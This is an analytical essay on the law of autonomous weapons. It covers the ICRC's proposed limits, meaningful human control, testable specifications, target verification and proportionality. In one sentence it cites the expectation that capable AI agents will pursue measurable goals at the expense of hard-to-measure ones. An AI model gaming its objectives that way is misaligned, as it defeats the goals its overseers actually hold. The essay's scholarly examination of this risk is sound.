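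It is less clear which weapons this would ban. The ICRC worries most about software that keeps learning after activation, because it may apply force in circumstances that nobody foresaw. The ICRC also names weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples, which could include any munition with an ordinary image classifier, even if its makers froze the software before testing. It objects to complex swarms because users can predict their behaviour only as a range of probabilities, but gunners also know only the probable scatter of their shells. A stronger objection is that testers may be unable to estimate the probabilities for a swarm.

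Each of the ICRC's limits has a part that engineers can build or measure and a part that somebody still has to judge:

| Limit | What engineers can build or measure | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only military objectives by nature | Which objects the profiles describe, and how often other objects match them in trials | Whether a type of object is military by nature, and whether destroying it offers an advantage that day |
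| No targeting of people | Whether a person can trigger the weapon | Whether a force is using an anti-vehicle weapon as a way of attacking people |
| Duration, area and number of strikes | A timer, a boundary and a counter, and whether they still work under jamming | How long, how large and how many for this mission |
| No civilians present | How many people and vehicles surveillance detected, and how long ago | Whether they are civilians, and whether others will arrive |
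| Supervision and deactivation | The time from an operator's command until the weapon stops | Whether the operator knows enough to supervise, and when supervision is not feasible |
| Effects that users understand, predict and explain | How closely users' forecasts match the results of trials | Whether the trials resemble the battlefield, and what counts as an explanation |

The timer, boundary and counter are the closest to complete requirements, because trials can resolve almost every remaining question once someone has chosen the numbers. The absence of civilians is much harder to turn into a requirement. A surveillance drone can confirm that a road was empty at dawn, but someone still has to predict whether it will stay empty.

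### Meaningful human control

Campaign groups usually demand "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase, as Sauer recounts in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). Sauer describes it as a positive obligation to keep people in control of force, which differs from banning a category of hardware. Almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside how far it depends on human input. Inspectors could count missiles under Cold War treaties, but to check human control they would have to examine the software, the crew and the procedures together.

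The phrase "meaningful human control" has spread well beyond the campaigners. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, has it in its full title.

In a statement to the Geneva meetings in January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that target people, as the ICRC does, and a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It would also accept the negotiators' phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because it cares more about the substance than the term. The ban on systems that lack control would be harder to apply than the ICRC's ban. An examiner can find out whether a target profile represents people, but would need an agreed test of control before deciding that a weapon inherently lacks it. Human Rights Watch offers part of such a test when it says that control is meaningful only if the weapon's effects are adequately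 predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible.

Article 36 objects more fundamentally to the idea that the right limits can make these weapons acceptable. In a 2019 policy note for the organisation, Maya Brehm argued that even a machine that picked only lawful targets would wrong the people it killed, because nobody would have considered them as individuals at the time. The law permits attacks on enemy soldiers but does not require them, so a human attacker can always decide to hold fire. Programming the decision in advance gives up that discretion. The ICRC shares some of these ethical concerns, but in its position paper it leaves them aside and argues from the law of targeting.

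Brehm also criticises safeguards that rely on an empty zone, a kind the ICRC recommends. An armed force that cannot tell civilians from fighters may clear everyone out of an area and then release the weapon there. People who stay behind or wander in may then have to show that they are not targets, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. Any requirement based on an empty zone would therefore have to specify what the weapon does if people are in it.

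Brehm's main evidence that profiles of people go wrong is the American "signature strikes", drone attacks in which people chose targets from patterns of behaviour associated with terrorism, without knowing who the individuals were. Critics objected that the categories did not match the legal ones and put civilian men of military age at particular risk. The strikes are good evidence against targeting people by profile, but they also show that having a human in the loop did not solve the problem, because humans took part in the decision before and during every strike.

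The ICRC's paper deals only with weapons that apply force themselves. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Article 36, also expresses concern about software that recommends targets, including in Gaza and Ukraine.

### Whether the law already requires these limits

Supporters of the commander-centred view object that the ICRC is presenting a new rule as existing law. Article 52 allows attacks on a civilian lorry while it carries ammunition to the front, and nothing in the Protocol limits any weapon to objects that are military by nature.

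The ICRC largely concedes the point about the limits. In August 2026 it told the Geneva group that a treaty should strengthen the law "beyond existing IHL" where necessary. It maintains that the duty to answer for every possible strike is already law, and that rigorous weapons reviews should already lead to many of its limits. But it admits that states disagree about what existing rules require. Its position has also hardened since ICRC (2022), whose list of limits mentioned objects that are military by nature only as an example of how states might restrict targets.

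Some of the limits would forbid attacks that are lawful today. Even if a force knew that every lorry in a stretch of desert belonged to the enemy's supply column, the restriction to objects that are military objectives by nature would prevent it from sending an autonomous weapon to attack them. The argument for accepting this is that people can follow and check a fixed rule more easily than a new judgement for each mission. The ICRC (2026) adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. The limits are still proposals. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

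### What present practice can prove

The ICRC describes its restriction on targets and its ban on targeting people as "grounded in present practice", because armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars. A critic can reply that this practice does not prove a legal duty. Practice becomes customary law only when states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and they may have kept these weapons away from people and towns only because the technology was not good enough.

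That reply would refute a claim that the limits are already customary law, but the ICRC uses practice mainly to show that armed forces can operate within such limits and that a ban would work best before the weapons exist. The evidence for this is fairly good, with one large exception. Armies have used mines against people on a vast scale, and the ICRC itself classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

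The record for newer weapons is also uncertain. Stop Killer Robots wrote that there were no verified reports of weapons choosing the target, time and place of an attack without human approval. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) likewise reports that the two organisations had not confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Yet the ICRC's position paper, which counts defensive guns and certain loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, describes the use of such weapons in armed conflict as "already a reality". The campaign and the news report are presumably referring to newer, offensive weapons. As forces adopt more loitering munitions, the argument from practice will weaken, which is partly why the ICRC wants a treaty soon.

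### Whether a ban would give up gains in precision

If machines made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, a ban on using them to target people could lead to more deaths. Brehm calls this an "imaginary techno-fix", because its supporters weigh a real risk against a device that nobody has built. Her objection is a fair answer to anyone who wants to field such weapons now, but a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because classifiers are improving and might one day recognise raised hands more reliably than a gunner at night.

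A further difficulty is that artillery shells cannot recognise surrender either, yet the law does not forbid gunners to shell an enemy trench because someone in it may be about to give up. The ICRC answers that autonomous weapons create problems that do not arise to the same degree when the user picks a specific target, time and place. The gunner has chosen the trench and the shells land soon afterwards, whereas an autonomous munition may search for hours and select targets during that time. But this difference is one of degree, and it would shrink if the munition searched only that trench for one minute.

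The ICRC also points out that earlier bans on weapons aimed at people still allowed similar technology aimed at equipment. States prohibited lasers designed to blind people before any had reached the battlefield, but lasers for use against equipment remained lawful. An anti-personnel ban would likewise leave states free to develop autonomous weapons against missiles and tanks. They would still lose any benefit that a more discriminating anti-personnel weapon might bring in an infantry fight, and no one has measured how large that benefit would be. Evidence of a large benefit would not answer Brehm's objection to killing people by profile, however accurate the profile is.

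## The view that each duty can be broken into parts and specified

People who disagree about whether the law requires a human to judge every strike can still agree on much of what a crew and its munition must be able to do. At a workshop held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC in June 2019, some participants expected better technology to remove most of the need for human control during an attack, while others thought the law would require human judgement however good the technology became. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) reports that both groups still expected users to control the weapon's settings, the environment of use and their own interaction with the weapon.

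The third view builds on this kind of agreement. Its supporters split a legal duty into tasks, assign each task to a person, a machine or an organisation, and write each assignment as a requirement with a test. No proposal discussed below sets out the whole method in exactly this form, but a single clause can show how it works.

### From a clause to a test

Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. One function this clause implies for the loitering munition in the invented case is confinement, which means it must not strike outside its 10 km square or after its two hours end.

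Several parties share that function. A planner chooses the square and the duration. The munition's software tracks position and time, and disarms the warhead at the limits. The unit that maintains the munition loads the correct software and checks the navigation equipment.

Engineers would need to measure how far past the boundary, or how long after the deadline, the warhead could still go off. A requirement might be that, with satellite navigation jammed, the munition disarms no more than 200 metres outside the square. To test this, they would jam the signal, fly the munition at the boundary from many directions and record where it disarms. If it passes on all 300 flights, they can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, because a munition with a 1 percent failure rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. They would keep the flight logs,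 the jamming settings and the software version so that an investigator could later check whether the munition used in combat matched the one they tested.

The force would still have to justify the 200 metres, perhaps by showing that the nearest village is 500 metres outside the square. The trials also cannot show whether the square was a sensible choice. A further requirement could oblige the planner to use a traffic survey less than 30 minutes old and to write down the reasons for choosing the square. An inspector can check the survey's age and confirm that the planner recorded reasons, but only another commander or lawyer can assess whether those reasons are good.

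The same steps applied to five duties give results like these:

| Duty | Function | Who performs it | Property and test | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Tell air-defence vehicles from lorries | Planner picks the profile, munition matches it | Share of lorries wrongly matched, in trials with mixed traffic | Sensor images and match scores |
| Choose means | Compare the weapons available | Commander and planning staff | How often staff pick the less harmful option, in planning exercises | Options considered and reasons |
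| Suspend the attack | Stop when new facts make the strike unlawful | Operator, radio link and munition | Time from new information to a stop, with a delayed link | Timed orders and responses |
| Limit effects | Keep strikes inside the area and period | Planner sets limits, munition enforces them | Overrun in metres and seconds, under jamming | Flight logs and software version |
| Supervise subordinates | Learn of errors and breaches, and act on them | Commander and reporting staff | Share of planted incident reports that reach the commander within a day | Reports, dates and action taken |

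Each row is simplified. Sari, for instance, divides target verification much more finely. The row on choosing means is the weakest, because examiners can mark an exercise only if they already agree which option was less harmful.

People can also meet a requirement without serving its purpose. An operator who must approve every strike may click "yes" each time without assessing the target. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon with such an operator is in effect an autonomous weapon disguised as a remote-controlled one. A better test would be to include some wrong targets and count how many the operator refuses.

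Engineers already write requirements of this sort for dangerous civilian machines. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars contain strict requirements for supervision, shutdown, reliability and operating limits. The same report splits human supervision into three conditions that testers could examine separately: the operator must understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a working means of doing so. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because factory robots, unlike weapons, don't face adversaries who try to jam them or deceive them with decoys. After making the comparison, the ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

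### Controls on the weapon, the environment and the interaction

The most developed list of what to specify is the one that Boulanin and colleagues drew up after the workshop. It has three groups of controls:

- *The weapon's parameters of use*: the types of target, the area and duration of operation, the effects of the warhead, and fail-safe mechanisms such as self-destruction.
- *The environment*: keeping civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings, or using the weapon only where there are none.
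- *Human-machine interaction*: supervising the weapon, being able to intervene or deactivate it, and training the people who do so.

The right mix of controls depends on the weapon, the place and the users. If an enemy can jam the radio link, supervision may fail, so users must rely more on narrow target profiles and fail-safes. If users cannot keep civilians out of the area or see who is in it, they need tighter limits on the weapon and closer supervision. The participants worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination is likely to fit every situation, but that in most foreseeable cases a force would need controls from all three groups.

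An advantage of the scheme is that it does not depend on any particular technology. Its weakness as a specification is that it does not specify how much to tighten one control when another is lost, such as how much smaller the square should become if a crew loses its link. Trials could supply a rough answer. If they showed that an operator with a working link catches half of the munition's mistakes, a crew without the link would have to halve the number of lorries the munition examines to keep the risk about the same, for example by flying it for one hour instead of two.

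The scheme does borrow a formula for one item. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke calculated the crew needed for unmanned vehicles as the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads on them, plus one safety officer. Twenty munitions with one payload each would need 41 people. An inspector could check that figure quickly, but a force that bought munitions to save manpower would probably refuse to assign that many people.

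The engineer Alan Backstrom and the targeting lawyer Ian Henderson approached the problem through weapons reviews in a 2012 paper, which Lawfare's *Readings* announced in draft. They wanted developers to know the relevant law while designing a weapon, and lawyers to know how soldiers would use it, so that the lawyers could write operating instructions that account for its technical weaknesses. If a sensor confuses lorries with missile launchers in fog, for example, the reviewers could forbid its use in fog. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines who must review weapons that use AI and what they must review. Boulanin and colleagues instead start from the specific attack and work back to design, and they insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

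### Tracking and tracing

A list of controls also needs criteria for when those controls add up to human control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two in 2018. The first, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

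If the crew would hold fire when civilians are standing beside an air-defence vehicle, a munition that dives whether or not civilians are there fails the tracking condition. A stop button doesn't change this if the operator has no time to press it. A munition that reliably broke off its attack when civilians were present could meet the condition without any operator watching. The tracing condition fails if the commander signed the mission order without knowing how often the munition confuses lorries with its targets.

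Both conditions suggest tests. For tracking, engineers could stage the same attack twice, changing only the morally relevant fact, and see whether the munition behaves differently. For tracing, examiners could question the commander about the weapon's limits before a mission. But the conditions do not specify which reasons the weapon must respond to, or how often it may fail. A tester would still need a list of situations and a pass mark, and the two camps at the 2019 workshop would probably write different lists.

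### Advance control directives

Tracing requires a person who understood the weapon in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a procedure for producing that understanding and a document to record it. The document, called an advance control directive, is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. It would authorise what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact, or when it acts too fast or too slowly for people to follow.

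Preparing the directive matters more than the commander's signature on it. The commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down fast engagements and speed up long, uneventful patrols so that a person could follow the decisions. The directive would then describe the weapon, the conditions it can work in, the authorised missions and the legal framework. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and any subordinates at the scene.

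In medicine, a directive carries less legal weight if the patient was poorly informed. Devitt argues similarly that a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot bear full moral responsibility for what follows. Examiners can therefore check, for example, whether the commander ever rehearsed the mission with a failed sensor or heavy traffic on the roads.

Devitt acknowledges that care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. Doctors have used them since the 1970s, and they have helped some groups, such as dementia patients. But there is a wealth of evidence that they do not improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. War is no easier to plan. Devitt notes that a detailed phased plan nearly led the British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

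Devitt hopes that directives will work better for machines than for patients, because designers can restrict what a machine does and it cannot change its mind. But when a care directive does not fit the case, a doctor and a relative can interpret it at the bedside, while nobody can do this for a munition that is out of contact. Patients also consent to risks to their own bodies, whereas most of the risk from a targeting directive falls on people who never saw it.

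### Autonomy Under Law Architecture

A signed directive cannot physically stop a munition. In November 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed a system in *Law at the Speed of AI* that would connect such a document to the machine it governs. They designed this system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, mainly for commercial AI agents but also apply it to defence.

A planner would write the mission order in the usual military format and attach programmable clauses to its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. When an officer approves the plan, it takes effect and the officer is recorded as the person who set its limits. Before the machine acts, software checks the proposed act against the clauses and allows it, denies it, refers it to a responsible person, or forwards it to another system that has the missing information. For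 some classes of engagement, the plan could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four clauses run on a dedicated chip inside the drone and two on a remote control system. The chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the plan, with or without a radio link. While out of contact, the drone is authorised to act only within the plan's limits. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records and receives any cancellation.

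This would be a good way to enforce a boundary or a time limit, but it does much less for some other duties. For target verification, the system would reject intelligence or sensor data whose source or integrity it cannot confirm. That would help against forged data, but a genuine picture of a civilian lorry would still pass the check. For the duty to suspend an attack, the proposal relies on limits set in advance and a hardware stop triggered by a cancellation command. If the enemy is jamming the link, the command may arrive too late, and the preset limits will not stop the attack if a bus drives into the permitted area.

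The proposal leaves judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. There is also no evidence yet of how much harm the architecture would prevent, because simulations comparing it with existing controls are still running. Blycha and colleagues have left the architecture's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

### What happens to an open standard in a specification

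A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because legislators decide what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because drivers, and later perhaps a court, have to work out what it requires in the circumstances. The duty to take feasible precautions is also a standard, as is the test of a reasonable commander's judgement. The central objection to the third view is that engineers who write such standards into a specification turn them into rules, and may change the duty by doing so.

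One danger is that the specification fixes a standard that ought to vary. The requirement for a traffic survey less than 30 minutes old is too lax for a force that already has a drone over the road. A force that has no drone and is trying to rescue a surrounded unit could perhaps lawfully rely on an hour-old report, but the specification would forbid it to launch the munition, and it might instead use unguided artillery that kills more civilians. What is feasible also changes over the years. Forces keep weapons such as the Phalanx for decades, and a figure that seems demanding when they buy one may be too lax by the time they retire it.

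The other danger is that people treat a minimum requirement as all they need to do. Once a contractor has met the 30-minute requirement, perhaps nobody will want to pay for five minutes. A commander who has completed a checklist has less reason to ask about a risk that is not on it. After a bad strike, the force may defend itself by saying it met the specification, although the legal question is whether the people responsible did everything feasible. Blycha and colleagues concede that the clauses do not constrain anything they omit. They also cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who expects highly capable AI agents to achieve measurable goals at the expense of goals that are hard to measure.

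Proportionality is the hardest case, because the law sets no ratio between civilian harm and military advantage. Engineers can test whether a weapon stays within a set limit on civilian casualties, but a strike within that limit may still be excessive if the target has little military value.

Blycha and colleagues answer that a specification need not replace the standard. In their method, drafters keep the standard in ordinary language and attach a rule that does not try to define it. Their example is an AI agent instructed to act "as a good agent". The attached rule requires it to call home five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. Similarly, a commander could have to follow the 30-minute rule and still owe the full duty to take feasible precautions.

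This answers the legal part of the objection, since complying with the rule would not excuse a breach of the duty. The practical part remains, because the rule alone determines what the machine does, and a person or court applies the standard only when reviewing the record afterwards. The method does allow a human or an AI model to check a proposed act against the ordinary-language wording beforehand. But a jammed munition cannot contact a human, so it would have to rely on the model, and whether a machine may make that judgement is the question in dispute in the first two views.

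### How far existing military rules answer the objection

Supporters can also reply that armed forces routinely turn standards into rules. Rules of engagement set out when and against whom soldiers may use force, and American forces have used casualty estimates to decide who must approve a strike. *The New York Times* reported in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians.

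The number 30 determined who had to decide on a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. That is probably the best use for a number attached to an open standard. A munition could likewise refer a target to its operator whenever it detects more than a set number of people nearby. But referral only helps if the person who receives it sometimes refuses. According to the same report, commanders in Iraq proposed more than 50 strikes that needed the defence secretary's approval, and he approved every one.

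These practices show that soldiers can work with numbers without giving up the legal standard behind them. They are a weaker precedent for numbers built into a weapon, partly because a headquarters can rewrite its rules of engagement overnight, whereas engineers may need months to change and retest software. Designers can partly solve this problem by specifying a range of settings and letting the commander choose among them on the day, but that requires more testing. Five sizes of area, four durations and three target profiles make 60 combinations, which would take 18,000 flights at 300 each. Engineers would have to test a sample and argue that the other combinations behave similarly.

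The larger difference is that people apply rules of engagement and can be more careful than the rules require. A pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside an authorised target can hold fire, even if nobody wrote a rule about buses. The reply therefore works well for decisions that people make before launch, and for weapons whose operators can still see the target and stop the attack. It hardly helps with a munition that has lost its link to its operator, because nobody can notice a bus that its designers failed to account for.

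## Distinction: who verifies the target, when, and with what certainty

Suppose the loitering munition has been circling for ninety minutes when its software matches a vehicle on the road to its profile of an air-defence vehicle. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but the crew last studied the square before launch and has never seen this vehicle. Either the crew fulfilled this duty at launch by making sure that anything the munition might strike would be a lawful target, or part of the duty remained unfulfilled when the vehicle appeared.

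The ICRC holds that the crew must finish verifying the target by the time it activates the weapon, as part of its argument that users are responsible for every strike the weapon might make. Sari argues that the duty to verify continues until the weapon has found a particular object. If the ICRC is right, engineers mainly have to specify what the crew must know and how tightly the crew must confine the weapon. If Sari is right, they must also specify what the weapon has to establish about the individual vehicle.

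### The four parts of verification

Article 57 uses the single verb "verify", which Sari divides into four activities:

- *Information gathering.* The attacker collects evidence about the object and the situation around it, for example by aerial reconnaissance.
- *Reliability assessment.* The attacker judges how far to trust that evidence. The American manual puts a review of its accuracy and reliability first in its list of feasible precautions.
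- *Legal characterisation.* The attacker decides whether the object meets the definition of a military objective and whether any rule protects it. Article 57 expressly mentions only this activity.
- *Individuation.* The attacker confirms that the object about to be struck is the one that the evidence and the legal judgement were about.

A crew can have excellent intelligence and a sound legal opinion on a rocket launcher and still fail at individuation by hitting the lorry parked beside it.

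Sari reads the article as requiring attackers to verify each individual target, because it refers to "the objectives to be attacked". An attacker may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing that a particular shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher. The ICRC's drafts of 1958 and 1973 also required attackers to identify the particular objective, and Denmark's manual instructs forces to use any information about the specific person or object.

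Courts have taken a similar approach. When the Yugoslavia tribunal examined the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and found none. It rejected a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In a case about Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful.

These cases are good evidence that an attacker may not treat an area containing both civilians and military objectives as a single target. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people aimed the weapons in each case. Legal experts also disagree about a closely related phrase, the "specific military objective" at which attackers must direct an attack. At a 2022 workshop that Bruun and colleagues describe, some experts thought it could mean a class of objects, such as tanks of a certain type,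 while others thought it had to mean one target. The United States has argued that a commander may use a weapon to engage specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it.

### Where NATO's targeting cycle performs each part

Armed forces already divide verification among many people. NATO forces follow a six-phase planning cycle for targets they know about in advance. Staff first search for objects of interest using preset standards, such as how precisely a sensor must locate an object. Analysts then build a folder of intelligence on each candidate and consult legal advisers. Most information gathering happens at this stage. In a separate quality control stage, staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is and how credible its sources are.

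At validation, reviewers formally decide whether the object described in the folder is a lawful target. The commander later approves a prioritised list of validated targets, which gives the headquarters a second chance to catch a legal error. But the reviewers have judged a description of the object, and days or weeks may pass before anyone attacks it.

Just before the attack, the aircrew or gunners must obtain positive identification. NATO defines this as recognition that gives "reasonable certainty" that a particular object in a particular place is a valid military objective. The attackers may recognise the object by sight, by its electronic signals or with equipment that tells friend from foe. Sari treats this step as the point of individuation, when the attacker singles out a specific target, and therefore as the moment when the attacker completes the duty to verify it.

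Some targets appear too suddenly for the full targeting cycle, so forces use a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. They gather the information in the "find" and "fix" steps, then track the individual object so that nobody confuses it with another. In the "target" step, one person with the necessary authority checks the legal position and the likely civilian harm, and approves the attack.

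Sari uses NATO doctrine to show where forces carry out each part of verification, but does not claim that the doctrine defines the law. Doctrine and law can diverge. Ekelhof points out that a crew can sometimes obtain formal positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is military.

No deployed weapon is known to carry out the whole cycle. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions used in Libya in 2020 had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that the munitions developed and validated their own targets.

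### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari models two Israeli weapons in simplified form and works out how each divides the four parts of verification between the operators and the weapon. One of them, the Harpy, is a loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars. Its operators program it to fly to an area, where it searches for radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures. If it finds a match, it dives onto the radar. The operators do not need to know beforehand where any radar is.

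The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and recognition software. Its manufacturer, Rafael, says the software uses deep learning before the strike to learn what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the pilot selects the target type and assigns a target to each weapon. In Sari's second model, the weapon itself searches an area for several types of target, such as air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, and chooses among those it finds. Rafael has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target only as a possible future addition.

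| Part of verification | Harpy model | SPICE-250 model |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Operators supply the signature library, munition detects emissions | Operators supply profiles of several target types, munition searches with its camera |
| Reliability assessment | Operators set the required certainty, munition compares each emission with the library | Operators set the required certainty, munition compares each object with learned features |
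| Legal characterisation | Operators, before launch | Operators, before launch, unless the software later changes the profiles |
| Individuation | Munition, just before it strikes | Munition, which ranks the candidates, tracks one and confirms the match before impact |

In both models the operators decide which categories are lawful targets, and the munition determines whether a particular object belongs to one. Sari considers the Harpy's role modest for two reasons. It recognises a hostile radar by its emission, the same feature that defines the category. It also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, so it does not have to track one object among many.

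The SPICE-250 model relies on *proxy features*, visible characteristics that usually accompany the legally relevant fact. A camera image cannot show that a vehicle belongs to an air-defence unit, so the software learns whatever features separated such vehicles from others in its training pictures. Ideally these would include the launch tubes. But if most of the launchers in the pictures stood under camouflage nets and most of the lorries did not, the software might learn to recognise nets. A farmer who covered a lorry with netting could then trigger a strike.

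Tracking adds another source of error, because the weapon must still be following the same vehicle when it arrives. A weapon that adjusted its own profiles would raise a more basic problem. Sari warns that such adjustments would blur the line between applying the operators' legal characterisation and making a new one.

Sari is too generous in treating a munition's comparison of an object with a stored profile as an assessment of reliability. Quality control at a headquarters includes checking whether a source is credible, and under one expert manual on air warfare, attackers should allow for enemy disinformation. A match score measures only how closely an object resembles the profile. A good inflatable decoy would score very high, and if the enemy put it beside a house, the munition could strike it and kill civilians.

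### Whether a crew can finish at activation

Sari's main objection to the ICRC is that the crew has no particular vehicle to classify at activation. Someone who insists that only humans may make the legal assessments must then either conclude that no weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful, or accept that a machine may carry out part of the verification. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the first conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

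Sari's objection is too strict for some settings. If a navy knows that only enemy warships are within a weapon's reach, it has verified the target by excluding everything else. The ICRC's proposed limits on area, time and target type are meant to bring users closer to being able to do this. The objection does hold for a crew searching a road full of lorries, because the crew cannot exclude everything else.

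Even at sea, the navy's knowledge can go out of date when a merchant ship arrives. The ICRC accepts that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It adds that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. It also quotes an expert study warning that classifying objects in advance would negate the duty to "continually validate the nature of a proposed target", though it allows some exception for military objectives by nature. The ICRC and Sari therefore agree that verification can continue after launch, but they disagree about whether software may do any of what the law requires during that time.

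The treaty text does not clearly exclude verification by software. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Sari argues that this leaves them free to choose their instruments. Sari also reads the French version, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", as not limited to natural persons. That reading has as weak a basis as Jensen's reading of the English text, because no delegate in 1977 had machines in mind. A better argument is that people have always verified targets with instruments, and that identifying a radar by its emissions already combines a factual finding with a legal category.

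The presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt is a harder case for Sari. Damian Copeland, who has written on legal reviews of autonomous weapons, argues that words such as "doubt" refer to human thinking. Sari replies that the presumption prescribes what must happen in case of doubt, not who must doubt. A weapon that holds fire below a set level of confidence would have the required effect. Most or all of the experts at the 2022 workshop were more cautious. They accepted that programmers might encode doubt, but only as a fail-safe in addition to a human evaluation.

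Sari also limits how much a force may delegate. If a person could feasibly verify the target with more certainty than the machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires the force to use that person, other things being equal. But if waiting for the person would destroy the military advantage, Sari would allow a machine to perform all four parts of verification, provided the verification is certain enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. In the example of the munition over the road, a crew with a working video link and ten seconds to spare would normally have to look at the target.

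### When the attacker can judge proportionality

An air-defence vehicle in an empty field and one outside a crowded market are both military objectives, but a strike on the second could kill dozens of civilians. The crew does not know at launch which one the munition will find. Sari concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected a specific target. The same is true of the duty to choose, among similar targets, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. The attacker also cannot finish choosing means that minimise civilian harm until that point. Sari therefore calls activation "the wrong legal moment" for most of the precautions.

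A force could deal with this in three ways. It could have the munition send images to a person who judges the likely harm, but that requires a working link and slows the attack. It could leave the judgement to software, but nearly everyone agrees that present systems cannot make it. Or it could program the munition to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. The third option is the least technically demanding, but a munition that avoided every risk to civilian property would rarely strike in inhabited areas.

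Sari's argument about timing goes too far if it implies that the crew has nothing to weigh at launch. Article 57 bars planners from launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, which requires them to forecast the harm beforehand. Suppose a quarter of the road in the square runs through a village, and enemy vehicles are equally likely to be anywhere along it. The crew should expect about one strike in four to occur in the village, and if a strike there would be excessive, it can redraw the square.

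A later check is needed as well as the forecast, because each strike must be proportionate in its actual surroundings, which can change after launch. The crew therefore also needs some means of responding to what the munition detects. This is compatible with Sari's insistence that the later timing does not excuse the people who launched the weapon.

### How certain the attacker must be

The Protocol does not specify how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The ICRC's 1987 commentary says that even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information, a standard that many lawyers reject as unrealistic. National manuals ask for different levels, which Sari compares:

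- The United Kingdom gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial".
- Norway allows an attack if it is more likely than not that the target is lawful.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief, which excludes attacks based on "mere speculation".

Only Norway's wording translates directly into a number, more than 50 percent. The American wording describes the attacker's state of mind, so two honest commanders with the same evidence could reach different conclusions. The British wording could be demanding or lenient, depending on what counts as substantial. A 17 percent chance that a vehicle is civilian might meet Norway's standard, but the French wording doesn't make clear whether that would count as reasonable certainty.

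Lawyers who reject a fixed threshold say these differences are unsurprising. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a single threshold neither reflects what armed forces do nor properly balances military need against humanitarian concerns. They point out that forces have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. For example, a soldier may see someone digging beside a road and not know whether the person is burying a bomb. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the situation, including what the attack would achieve and what harm a mistake would cause. Schmitt and Schauss express how such factors relate in formulas, but they warn against using the formulas to calculate an answer and decline to name a threshold.

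Sari agrees that the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the risk of misidentification. This suits ordinary cases. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop what looks like an incoming missile cannot wait for the evidence it would want before bombing a parked vehicle. But on a sliding scale, a large enough military advantage could justify attacking something that is probably civilian. The presumption of civilian status has no exception for valuable targets, so a force that uses such a scale should also set a minimum certainty below which no advantage justifies an attack.

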